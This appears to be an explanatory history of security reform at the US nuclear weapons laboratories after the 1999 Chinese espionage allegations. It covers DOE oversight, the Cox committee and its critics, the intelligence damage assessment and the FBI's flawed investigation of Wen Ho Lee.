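# Security reform at US nuclear weapons laboratories after the 1990s espionage controversies

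## How the weapons laboratories kept secrets before 1999

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. In 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had stolen secret design information about American warheads, and for about a decade afterwards the government tried to change how the laboratories protect secrets. It investigated suspects, created a new agency, restricted visitors, counted disks, replaced computers and opened the contract to run Los Alamos to competition. The laboratories already had plenty of security rules in 1999, but it was hard to find anyone with the authority, money and motive to enforce them.

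### Who owned the laboratories and who ran them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories, but an operating contractor, such as a university or company, hires the scientists, manages the site and carries out DOE's rules. This government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army Corps of Engineers and the University of California jointly managed the work on the atomic bomb. The university still ran Los Alamos in 1999.

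The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB, 1999), a body of outside advisers to the White House, gave a detailed account of how this worked in practice. President Clinton asked it to review the laboratories in March 1999, and a four-member panel under former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in about 90 days. The panel wrote angrily and let senior officials speak anonymously, so its characterizations deserve some caution. Many of its dates and figures are more reliable because they come from audits and DOE's own annual reports.

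When the panel asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." A laboratory worker might answer to headquarters in Washington, a field office in another state, the contractor, a team leader from a university or the laboratory's director. Until early 1999 Sandia answered to nine DOE security organisations. An area office of about 55 federal employees dealt with Sandia directly and reported to a field office in Albuquerque with about 1,300 staff. Several programme offices at headquarters also oversaw the parts of the work that concerned them.

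The panel compared DOE with the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys America's spy satellites. That agency typically kept one or two people at each of its largest contractors and managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers. The panel conceded that building satellites and running a weapons laboratory are different jobs. The comparison therefore does not prove that DOE could have managed with so few people, but it does suggest that DOE's thousands of overseers were not giving it control.

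The way DOE budgeted for security also blurred responsibility. The money was spread over many offices, and managers could divert it to other priorities. DOE also had little leverage over contractors that performed badly. In March 1998 the Nuclear Command and Control System Support Staff, a federal group that reviews how the government handles nuclear weapons, concluded that, short of ending a contract, DOE had no adequate system of penalties and rewards for day-to-day security.

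As early as 1949, Admiral Gingrich, the departing security director of the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's forerunner, told Congress that the field offices had taken over so many functions that he had little real authority left. The merger that created DOE in 1977 did not help, because it combined more than 40 agencies and left weapons work competing for attention with energy policy and, later, the clean-up of old nuclear sites. Weapons-related programmes still took about a third of DOE's $18 billion budget in 1999, but few of the nine Energy Secretaries who had served by then had a background in national security.

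### Clearances, fences and networks

Employees needed a Q clearance to see weapons secrets. The government granted it after a background investigation, and it made them eligible to see Restricted Data, the legal category of secret information about nuclear weapons design and nuclear material. Under the need-to-know rule, they could read a given document only if their job also required it. A cleared chemist who studied how plutonium corrodes, for example, was not entitled to read the plans of a warhead's firing system.

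In practice, DOE gave clearances to many people who did not need them, according to findings collected by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. DOE's Inspector General reported in 1990 and 1991 that one weapons laboratory had given Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need access to classified information. A 1992 report to the Secretary described a policy at the laboratories of clearing every employee. Some people held clearances only to shorten the walk from the car park to the office. Each unnecessary clearance added to the backlog of investigations and made the protection of secrets more dependent on the need-to-know rule, which relies on colleagues asking one another awkward questions.

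The laboratories also had a series of increasingly secure areas. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004), Congress's audit agency, described them in *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). It used the definitions in DOE's manual at the time, so some details may differ from the rules of the 1990s. "Special nuclear material" here means plutonium and enriched uranium, which DOE sorts into categories by type and amount, with Category I the most sensitive.

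| Security area | What staff may keep there | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Property Protection Area | Nothing classified | Locks, access controls, guards, signs against trespassing |
| Limited Area | Classified documents, media and parts in approved containers, vaults or vault-type rooms; Category III nuclear material | Physical barriers, means of detecting intruders, escorts for visitors |
| Exclusion Area | As in a Limited Area | Further barriers inside a Limited Area; escorts for visitors without both a DOE clearance and a need-to-know |
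| Protected Area | As above, plus Category II nuclear material | Perimeter sensors and alarms, vehicle barriers, inspections on the way in and out, identity checks |
| Material Access Area | As above, plus Category I nuclear material | Barriers strong enough to delay an intruder |

A vault-type room is an alarmed, access-controlled room that DOE has approved for holding classified material. Los Alamos had 142 of them before managers began to close some in the 2000s.

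Physical security increased with the nuclear material in an area. Documents or disks describing a warhead could be kept in a Limited Area if they were in an approved container or vault-type room. Vehicle barriers and exit inspections began further in, where the plutonium was. This arrangement made good sense against an armed raid, since thieves would have to carry the plutonium out. It gave much less protection against a cleared employee copying information and leaving with it.

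The laboratories also separated their computers, with classified work on one network and everything else on others. When GAO visited in 2007 and 2008, Los Alamos had five networks, one of them classified. This separation depended on users following the rules. In 1986 DOE inspectors warned that an authorised user at one weapons laboratory could remove a file's classification unnoticed and move the file from the secure part of the system to the open part. In 1994 an internal DOE review found that users of unclassified computers were still compromising classified information, and the reviewers blamed poor training and weak enforcement.

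### What changed after the Cold War

In the 1980s DOE worried mainly about terrorism. After a January 1983 report on how vulnerable the weapons sites were to attack, the department began a five-year building and buying programme that roughly doubled its security budget and paid for guards, helicopters, fortified towers and alarms. Some sites acquired more than they needed. In 1996 the Inspector General found that Los Alamos held more than four weapons for every armed officer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the perimeters were formidable, but noted that a foreign agent who probably could not shoot his way in could still apply for an access pass and start a conversation.

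The kind of theft to worry about changed after the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and designers came to rely on computer simulation to judge whether a weapon would work. The results of decades of testing went into computer codes, which are easier to carry than paper and useful to any country that wants to improve its warheads without testing. The panel ranked this computing research particularly high among the targets of foreign intelligence services. A DOE counterintelligence study had warned in 1990 that freer movement of goods, services and information was making it easier for spies to find the pieces they were missing.

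At the same time, the laboratories were opening up. By June 1990 DOE had signed 157 bilateral research agreements, including some with the Soviet Union and China. Some of these agreements served security directly, because after the Cold War the government wanted help keeping nuclear material out of the wrong hands. The laboratories also depended on foreign talent, as they had since the Manhattan Project, when Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe worked at Los Alamos. Non-citizens earned 27 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 1985 and 40 per cent in 1995. The number of foreign visitors to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 a year in the late 1980s to 5,900 a year in the mid-1990s.

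DOE's spending on safeguards and security, by contrast, fell by about a third over roughly the same decade, and cuts in the early and mid-1990s reduced the number of protective officers by 40 to 50 per cent. In 1997 DOE budgeted only $3.7 million for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and frustrating foreign spies, and spent $2.3 million. Numerous officials told the panel that Hazel O'Leary, Energy Secretary from 1993, had weakened the sense of threat by promoting openness and ending some of her predecessor's security programmes. But these officials belonged to the bureaucracy she was trying to change, and tighter budgets contributed at least as much to the decline in guard numbers.

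Control of documents loosened as well. GAO reported in 1991 that Livermore could not adequately account for its secret documents, and DOE attributed the problem to the laboratory's multiple independent document-control systems. DOE's annual security review for 1994 found more faults in marking, tracking, protecting and storing classified material than in any other area. Occasionally a site declared thousands of documents lost. Nobody could tell whether a missing document had been shredded or had reached a foreign government, because the records that might have shown this were unreliable.

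### Two decades of warnings

The government already knew most of this. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999), a summary of testimony to Congress, describes 20 years of repeated GAO reports on weaknesses in DOE's security. GAO issued five critical reports on the subject in 1991 alone.

After a classified GAO report in 1977, a DOE assistant secretary set up an independent group to check the safeguards at the weapons laboratories. It found them ineffective at sensitive sites that DOE's own security office was giving passing grades. By 1982 GAO was urging DOE to bring such a group back. In 1988 GAO found a backlog of more than 120,000 personnel investigations, compared with 13,000 in 1947. That year it also reviewed 637 visitors from countries that DOE classed as sensitive. About a tenth had links to organisations suspected of nuclear weapons work, and DOE had not requested background data on them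 before they came. In 1991 GAO counted more than 220 weaknesses that DOE's inspectors had found in the computer systems of 16 facilities.

According to GAO's *DOE's Safeguards and Security Oversight*, DOE's own Office of Security Affairs rated security at some facilities and laboratories as marginal in 1997. The office told the Secretary that the department's way of managing security "does not work as intended". Fultz (1998), in *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist*, told a House subcommittee that the visitor programme still had faults in October 1998, a year after a critical GAO report on it.

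Some of the warnings led to attempts at reform, but these tended to end when the officials behind them left. Admiral James Watkins, Energy Secretary under the first President Bush, commissioned a task force that severely criticised DOE's management of security in December 1990, but a new administration with other priorities took office two years later. In late 1996 Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up a list of measures, which his successors dropped when he left. The department had a new Secretary every two and a half years on average, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next one to take over.

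An audit finding is evidence of a weak control, but seldom of a stolen secret. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticized the laboratories severely, yet said that hard evidence pointed to only sporadic penetrations by foreign services. The audit findings varied in importance, and some concerned forklifts. A laboratory manager with a fixed budget could reasonably ask which of several hundred weaknesses mattered, and officials at one laboratory at first refused to close a gap because nobody had estimated the probability of a loss. But espionage is designed to leave no trace, and with poor document records and few counterintelligence staff, the laboratories had no good way to estimate that probability before a secret was lost.

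### The directive of February 1998

The White House acted before the public knew about the suspected espionage. In April 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, gave Energy Secretary Federico Peña a highly critical assessment of DOE's counterintelligence. In July DOE officials briefed the President's National Security Advisor on suspected Chinese espionage, and he asked the National Counterintelligence Policy Board, an interagency committee, to review the department. The board reported in September that the problems had been on record for at least ten years and that DOE had carried out few of the earlier recommendations. It made 25 new recommendations and proposed that the President issue an order. Several officials doubted that an instruction from the Secretary would be enough and thought, according to one account, that "if the President spoke, the bureaucracy might at least listen."

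Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61) on 11 February 1998, after agencies had spent the winter arguing over who would report to whom. The full text is classified, but PFIAB's unclassified summary, *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, gives the main provisions. Clinton split counterintelligence from foreign intelligence and had both offices report directly to the Energy Secretary. A senior FBI executive would head the new Office of Counterintelligence. Laboratory directors became directly accountable to the Secretary for counterintelligence at their sites. Counterintelligence officers there would report to the new office and have access to the laboratory director. DOE was also to write counterintelligence goals and performance measures into the laboratories' contracts, which began to address the complaint that it had no leverage over its contractors.

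The Congressional Research Service (2003) described the new office as the first independent counterintelligence office in DOE's history. According to Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, the department's counterintelligence budget had risen from $2 million in 1995 to $31 million. The directive dealt with spies and the people they might recruit, but it left the new office and DOE's security staff to work out specific measures for protecting classified information later.

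Carrying out Clinton's order took more than a year. The new director started on 1 April 1998, visited eight DOE operations offices and nine laboratories, and on 1 July, the day after Peña resigned, delivered the study Clinton had ordered. Bill Richardson became Secretary on 18 August and sent the White House an action plan on 13 November. Clinton had allowed 120 days for the plan, and DOE was more than three months late whether one counts from the signing or from the new director's arrival.

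Some of the delay came from the change of Secretary, and the rest from disputes over lie-detector tests and over whether the programme should cover laboratories that did no weapons work. DOE accepted the tests only after the National Security Advisor and the Director of Central Intelligence intervened. Some officials declined to help, saying it would not work. The final plan contained 46 actions, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Status of the U.S. Department of Energy's Counterintelligence Implementation* (1999). DOE issued it to the laboratories on 4 March 1999, and within days the allegations about China were front-page news.

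## Working out what China had obtained

The allegations of March 1999 went back to a series of Chinese nuclear tests and to a document that reached the CIA in 1995. Officials who studied the document mostly agreed that China had obtained secret information about American warheads, but they disagreed about where the information had come from and how much it had helped China.

### The tests and the walk-in

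In the early 1990s China's long-range missiles were in fixed silos and carried warheads of several megatons, comparable to American designs of the late 1950s. A missile on a lorry or a submarine is harder to find and destroy, but it can lift less, so it needs a warhead with more explosive power per kilogram. From 1992 to 1996 China conducted nuclear tests that looked like work on such a warhead. The House Select Committee drew this conclusion in *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) from data on Chinese warhead yields, earlier Chinese testing practice and the missiles that China was developing.

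The tests did not show that China had stolen anything. American officials suspected theft because they did not think Chinese science was advanced enough to produce such warheads unaided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had predicted in April 1984 that China would have more compact warheads by the 1990s, according to the National Security Archive's *DIA Scoops Cox Report* (1999). The agency expected China to draw on open contact with American scientists as well as on covert collection.

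In 1995 a walk-in, the intelligence term for a volunteer source, approached the CIA outside China and handed over an official Chinese document marked secret. It contained design information on the W-88, the compact warhead of the Trident II submarine missile and the most advanced in the American arsenal, and technical information on five other warheads. The document reportedly dated from 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a survey of the affair last updated in 2006.

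The CIA later determined that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, which raised the question of why China would reveal its own spying. The Congressional Research Service collected several theories, but the question has not been publicly settled. China may have wanted to make its arsenal look more formidable, to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or to cast suspicion on Chinese students there so that they would return home. It may also have blundered. Someone else could have planted the papers, or the walk-in may have wanted money.

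Despite doubts about the person who delivered the document, analysts at the CIA and elsewhere concluded that it contained American design information. Government specialists, including scientists from the weapons laboratories, spent months assessing its contents and could compare its figures with real American secrets. But an intelligence service that chooses which document to hand over also influences what the other side investigates. DOE and the FBI pursued the loss of the W-88 information, but by 3 January 1999 neither had begun to investigate the loss of information on the other five warheads.

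### A committee set up to look at satellites

The House of Representatives created its select committee on 18 June 1998 to find out whether two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired the committee of five Republicans and four Democrats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee turned to the laboratories on 15 October 1998, when Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had led a study of missile threats, told it of a problem there. It took testimony on nuclear secrets from DOE, the CIA and the FBI on only two days, 12 November and 16 December. All nine members approved the classified report on 30 December. After months of negotiation with the White House over what to release, the committee published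 an 871-page version on 25 May 1999.

The committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every warhead then deployed on an American intercontinental missile. It also reported thefts of information about the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast. It judged that the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources" and would help it build small warheads for mobile missiles, which it might begin deploying in 2002. The committee went further in its overview, saying that China now had design information "on a par with our own".

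It also wrote that the laboratories "almost certainly remain penetrated by the PRC today". The published evidence for this was mostly weak defences, past cases and one continuing investigation. DOE's new counterintelligence chief had said in November 1998 that the department's programme did not meet even minimal standards. Sandia was sending more than 250,000 unmonitored emails a week. Laboratory scientists had once met foreign counterparts at an Albuquerque Holiday Inn to get round their own security procedures.

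The committee's best-documented case concerned Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. In December 1997 he pleaded guilty to passing classified information to Chinese scientists during a visit in 1985. He had answered questions and drawn diagrams about using lasers to create miniature fusion explosions, which can help scientists study nuclear weapons without testing them. Lee also admitted telling Chinese weapons scientists in 1997 about research on detecting submarines. A court gave him a year in a halfway house, a $20,000 fine and 3,000 hours of community service. The committee also described an American scientist on an exchange visit whose hosts pressed him to solve a weapons problem. He offered an analogy instead and saw at once that they had understood the hint.

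Both cases show how someone with a clearance could carry information out of a laboratory in their memory. The committee inferred, partly from evidence it could not publish, that China still had agents inside the laboratories in 1999, but these cases do not show that.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons-Related Recommendations of the Cox Committee* lists eight proposals bearing on the laboratories:

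- The President should report to Congress at least every six months on the government's response to Chinese espionage.
- DOE should urgently create an effective counterintelligence programme and then sustain it.
- Congressional committees should check whether President Clinton's directive of February 1998 had enough money behind it and whether DOE needed to do more.
- The executive branch should assess the damage from security breaches at the laboratories since the late 1970s.
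- The committees should bring forward legislation if these aims required it.
- The inspectors general of five agencies should examine the risks of scientific exchanges with China, and the agencies should send Congress the results by 1 July 1999.
- Congress should consider whether DOE ought to keep responsibility for nuclear weapons.
- Congress should insist that intelligence agencies obey the law requiring them to notify it of such thefts.

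None of the eight referred to computers, although the committee had complained that staff could still move classified files to unclassified systems without being noticed, a problem DOE's inspectors had warned about in 1986.

### The intelligence agencies' answer

The damage assessment came out before the public version of the report that had called for it. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, appointed Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programmes, to lead it in February 1999. Walpole's team drew on eight government bodies, including DOE and the FBI, and on weapons designers from all three laboratories. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), he told the team to separate what they knew, did not know and could not know from what they judged on evidence or speculated from experience.

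Tenet then asked an outside panel to check the result. Some people in Washington suspected that the administration might slant its findings to protect its policy of engagement with China. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the panel, which included the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and the nuclear weapons veteran John Foster. The panel questioned Walpole's team, agreed with its conclusions and helped write the unclassified findings, which Tenet released on 21 April.

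The Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* gives the assessment team's key findings in full. The team concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by letting it concentrate on promising designs and avoid dead ends. China had at least basic design information on several modern American reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, including the one for the W-88. The team could not determine whether China had acquired blueprints. It thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones.

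The team also listed other sources of Chinese progress, including conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents and China's own research, and said that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that "we can't determine how much they got" from espionage. The team added that China had so far deployed no new nuclear weapon and had not visibly modernised its existing forces.

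In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), Jeremiah's panel said the intelligence agencies had too few technical analysts and linguists, since they had to pull people off other work to do the assessment. It asked for a separate study of all formal and informal contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists, and warned against losing the value of those contacts while protecting secrets. It noted that countries had been obtaining American secrets for decades without catching up, because American research moved faster, but said recent research cuts made each loss more serious.

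These conclusions got less attention than the committee's. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained in June that the assessment had been overlooked amid a "political firestorm" of hearings and reports.

### Spratt and the claim of parity

John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, voted for the committee's report but criticized it in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. He wrote that the record on nuclear espionage was thin because the committee had started so late. It had relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to judge the value of what China had taken, and had not called laboratory veterans such as Foster or Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The Jeremiah panel, by contrast, had Foster as a member.

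Spratt objected mainly to the word "design". The committee's overview opened by saying that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced weapons, which readers could easily take to mean all seven warheads. Spratt set out the intelligence agencies' best estimate, which was narrower.

| Warhead | Missile | Designed at | What China obtained, as Spratt reported the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
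| W-88 | Trident II | Los Alamos | Design information on the warhead and reentry vehicle, 1984–88 |
| W-70 | Lance (short-range) | Livermore | Design information, late 1970s |
| W-76, W-78 | Trident I, Minuteman III | Los Alamos | Classified information on reentry vehicles and weight-to-yield ratios, but no design information, 1984–88 |
| W-62, W-87 | Minuteman III, Peacekeeper | Livermore | The same |
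| W-56 | Minuteman II | Livermore | Not on his list |

The W-88 was the only advanced weapon on this list whose design information was known to have been lost. Spratt granted that China had tested something derived from the W-88, but China had not reproduced the weapon, which had several thousand parts and sophisticated electronics. He also corrected the committee's statement that the United States had never deployed a neutron weapon, when it had deployed three.

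China had conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The committee argued that 45 tests were too few for China to have developed advanced warheads without help. Spratt argued from the same gap that China could not be on a par with the United States, whatever it had stolen. His argument is stronger, because the committee assumed that a late starter needs as many tests as a pioneer, although China could learn a great deal from published physics and from knowing that small warheads worked.

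Spratt agreed with the committee's central conclusion that China was aggressively seeking American technology, partly by espionage, and that better security would probably have prevented most of the losses.

### The Stanford assessment

The longest technical criticism came in December 1999 from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) covered Chinese politics, nuclear weapons, laboratory exchanges and rockets. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on warheads. He complained that the Cox committee never said what China had learned beyond what was already public, whether China could turn the information into new weapons without testing, or how much such weapons would matter to American security.

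Panofsky thought the danger was small on each point. The W-88 was about thirty years old, and he thought nobody would copy a warhead from partial information, though China might use some of its principles. The three computer codes that the committee said China had acquired were ordinary reactor-engineering programs, available worldwide. A smaller warhead would mainly let China put missiles on lorries, where they could survive an attack. Panofsky thought this might make a crisis more stable, since a country confident that its missiles will survive has less reason to fire them early.

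China could put a warhead it tested in the early 1990s onto a missile years later without breaking the test ban, a possibility that Panofsky's argument about testing does not rule out. He considered it extremely unlikely that China would deploy a new design without a test. But the suspicious tests took place before China stopped testing in 1996, and he accepted that one device resembled the W-88 in principle. The assessment also wrongly dates the Jeremiah review to 1998.

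Some of the Stanford group also had professional ties to the institutions being criticised. Marco Di Capua, who defended the exchange programme with Chinese weapons scientists, was responsible for Chinese affairs in a Livermore arms-control group, and the editor, Michael May, had once directed the laboratory. Di Capua usefully explained that five government bodies approved each topic in advance and that counterintelligence officers oversaw the visits. The committee had offered no public evidence that secrets had leaked through these exchanges.

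### The replies

Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director and counsel, replied to the Stanford group on the committee's behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said that the report was factually accurate and that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. He described the critique as an attempt to restate its authors' views on relations with China. Cox had earlier insisted that the committee "reported only facts", and the Stanford group quoted him at the start of a chapter on the report's errors.

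Outsiders could not check Rostow's claim about classified evidence. But the Jeremiah panel, which had seen the classified assessment, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had reviewed more than 700 documents, both backed the cautious version. The board rejected the extreme views that China had learned almost nothing or had nearly duplicated the W-88, and called the April assessment the most accurate account.

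China denied the spying allegations. In July 1999 it announced that it had mastered both the neutron bomb and the miniaturisation of warheads, and said this followed naturally from its earlier work on atomic and hydrogen bombs. The physicist Gordon Prather also doubted the spying in a report released that month by the Republican politician Jack Kemp. He blamed the Clinton administration, arguing that DOE had declassified so much under its openness policy that China had no need to steal.

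### Where the information came from and what it was worth

The evidence varies in strength for three claims that politicians in 1999 often treated as one allegation: that information had been stolen, that the laboratories were to blame, and that Chinese power had grown.

The claim that China obtained American secrets by espionage is well supported. The intelligence agencies, their reviewers and Spratt all accepted it, based on the 1995 document and other classified material. The public evidence was thinner, and Panofsky said only that the document would prove a leak if it was genuine and contained information that was not already public.

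The evidence that the warhead information came from a laboratory is much weaker. DOE's weapons complex, the Defense Department and its contractors all held information about the W-88, so the document could not show where the leak had occurred. The FBI suspected a Livermore scientist of leaking W-70 information, but prosecutors never charged him. In the W-88 case, the FBI focused on Los Alamos and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, until it widened its inquiry in April 1999. Peter Lee, a laboratory employee, did leak information, but it concerned laser fusion, and DOE had declassified it by the time he confessed.

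The information probably sped up Chinese weapons work, but by how much is still unknown. Even the House Select Committee, which was sure that China had saved years, conceded that judging the acceleration was complicated "because so much is unknown". Spratt and the committee agreed that the United States kept an overwhelming military advantage. Clinton pointed out in April 1999 that China had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, against more than 6,000 American ones.

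Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who visited Chinese weapons facilities in the 1990s, later argued in a book that China had made its main advances without espionage. His Chinese hosts told him that they had begun research on smaller warheads in the 1970s but lacked the computers they needed and did not succeed until a test on 25 September 1992. The hosts had an obvious interest in claiming the credit. The US government delayed the book while it reviewed the manuscript, and Stillman sued for the right to publish it.

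Hui Zhang of Harvard has since used Chinese-language sources that earlier writers had not. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, published in November 2025, he describes the purpose of each Chinese test up to 1996. In a paper from the same year, *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications*, he concludes that China can build smaller and lighter warheads than outsiders had commonly thought. His findings show that China did reach the goal that worried the committee, and they weaken the old assumption that Chinese designers were too backward to do so.

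The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, has responded to Zhang by suggesting, based on unclassified American data, that one of these warheads, known as the "535", could be a Chinese version of the W-88. The suggestion applies at least to the second stage, which produces most of a thermonuclear weapon's power. Copying would be expected to produce a similar size and yield, but so would two sets of engineers working independently on the same problem.

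### What the government did with the uncertainty

The agencies could not trace the leak, so the government had no specific weakness to fix and instead tightened almost all security at the laboratories. On the day Tenet released the assessment, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson listed the measures already under way, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chinese Nuclear Espionage Allegations & Security of US Labs* (1999). He had ordered a stand-down of classified computers at the weapons laboratories and more than doubled the counterintelligence budget, to $39.2 million for 2000. He was also introducing lie-detector tests for staff on the most sensitive programmes and background checks on visitors from sensitive countries.

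These were reasonable precautions if a laboratory was the source. The general finding also justified stronger counterintelligence, since the intelligence team thought China was still collecting aggressively. But lie-detector tests at Los Alamos would do nothing about a leak from a missile contractor. Clinton seems to have seen this, because after his briefing on the assessment he asked the National Counterintelligence Policy Board to look for weaknesses at nuclear weapons institutions other than the laboratories.

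Congress concentrated on DOE. The committee had asked Congress to reconsider the department's control of nuclear weapons, and in September 1999 it passed a law creating a new agency to run the weapons complex. In October 2000, news reports said that the FBI had shifted its inquiry significantly towards the Pentagon, its facilities and its contractors. By then, intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more classified information about American missiles, including their heat shields, than about the warheads.

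## Investigating a suspected insider: the Wen Ho Lee case

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist, worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that develops computer codes for designing nuclear weapons. The FBI investigated him for almost three years as the suspected source of the W-88 information but never showed that he had given it to China. Near the end of the investigation, it discovered that Lee had copied a large collection of weapons-design software onto portable tapes, seven of which investigators could not find.

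Most of what is known about the investigation comes from an internal Justice Department review. Attorney General Janet Reno appointed a federal prosecutor, Randy Bellows, to lead it in May 1999. His team collected about 42,000 pages of documents, held about 170 interviews and a year later delivered the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report on the Handling of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Investigation* (2000). The public version is heavily redacted, with most of the names removed. According to its opening chapter, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, the FBI investigated Lee three times. It handled the first investigation, from 1982 to 1984, competently and the two later ones badly.

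### How the inquiry narrowed to one man

In 1995 DOE asked a panel of weapons experts what China had obtained. The panel found that China had some classified information, but DOE's intelligence office told the FBI that the loss was larger. The difference mattered because far fewer sites had held everything the FBI believed was missing than had held the limited information. FAS (2001), a scientists' group that campaigns against excessive government secrecy, highlighted the review's remark that the government had spent "years investigating the wrong crime".

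DOE itself carried out the first inquiry into the source, from September 1995 to May 1996. The FBI lent it one agent, closed its own preliminary inquiry into Lee and waited for the result. According to Bellows, in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, the agent and a single DOE investigator made only four trips between them, interviewed only three people and spent two weeks looking through records at Los Alamos and two at Livermore. They kept interviews to a minimum to avoid alerting a spy, so they did not speak to the scientists who could have told them how widely design information circulated. They ruled out Livermore after a misunderstanding with a scientist there, and never visited Sandia or Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads.

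The FBI agent knew this was only a start, and in March 1996 he wrote a plan for further inquiries at six sites. DOE's intelligence office cut the plan from the report it sent to the FBI, removed a third suspect and changed the report's status from "pending" to "closed". The final version named Lee and his wife, Sylvia, who also worked at the laboratory, as "the most logical suspects". The agent never saw this version, although his name was on the cover.

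On 30 May 1996, two days after receiving the report, the FBI opened a full investigation into the couple and no one else. An FBI supervisor who later arrived in Albuquerque read the report, called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

Bellows accepted that Lee should have been among the people investigated. Lee had met Chinese nuclear scientists on two trips to China, and his wife had often hosted Chinese delegations. In 1982 he had also telephoned the Livermore scientist whom the FBI suspected of leaking neutron-bomb information, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lee said he had not known about that investigation.

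### The dispute over ethnic profiling

Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. One document seems to support him. In June 1995 a DOE investigator proposed starting the investigation with American citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the warhead, on the grounds that China preferred to recruit them.

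Bellows found no evidence that anyone carried out this proposal. He concluded that the inquiry had many faults but that racism was not one of them. The investigators had collected and read all the files on people who had access to W-88 information, had travelled to China or had hosted Chinese visitors. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in the report, nine were American-born. Bellows found that Lee's name kept coming up because of his link to the earlier espionage case and because the FBI already had an open inquiry on him.

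Gehrke (2001), in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review*, pointed out that other officials had said the opposite. Lee's supporters did not accept the finding either. One of them, Cecilia Chang, said in Fox News' *Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report* that a review by a federal prosecutor could not be objective.

Bellows had good evidence that the investigators did not look only at Chinese Americans. It is harder to know whether Lee's ancestry affected how they judged him. Bellows relied partly on the investigators' own denials, and scientists with family ties to China were probably more likely to travel there or befriend Chinese visitors. He found no legitimate reason for dropping the third suspect, and thought DOE had done it to make the case against the Lees look stronger.

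### Almost three years without a search

The FBI's Albuquerque office gave the case to one agent, who also had other work. For much of the investigation, the case was the lowest priority in the office's foreign intelligence programme, which was itself one of the office's lowest priorities. Headquarters sent two agents to help, but the office put both on other cases.

In November 1996 the FBI agents asked headquarters whether they could search Lee's computer. A lawyer there said they needed either a court order or an on-screen banner warning users that the laboratory might monitor them. The agents were wrongly told that the laboratory's computers had no banners. Lee had also signed a form in April 1995 consenting to monitoring. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI could lawfully have searched his computer in 1996, and probably in 1994, when he was still moving files.

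The agents instead sought an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a secret court approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The Justice Department office that handled such applications rejected theirs in the summer of 1997. One argument against the application was that Lee's sympathies lay with Taiwan rather than the People's Republic. Another was that he had made no secret of his visits to China.

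The Attorney General's Review Team thought the draft application met the legal standard and that the FBI had weakened it by leaving out helpful facts. But the draft also repeated DOE's mistaken account of what China had obtained, so in hindsight the government could not properly have submitted it to a judge. The FBI appealed to Reno, who passed the matter to an official with almost no experience of such cases. He too decided against the FBI, and nobody told Reno.

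Meanwhile Lee kept his access to secrets. The FBI had asked for this at first, so that he would not realise he was under suspicion. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that it should no longer take the investigation into account when deciding on Lee's access. DOE did nothing until December 1998, when its new counterintelligence chief, Ed Curran, learned that Lee still had access. Officials had considered what Lee was working on, not what he had access to. He could still enter a vault containing 50,000 classified documents and log on to the classified weapons computers, and the FBI did not have him under surveillance.

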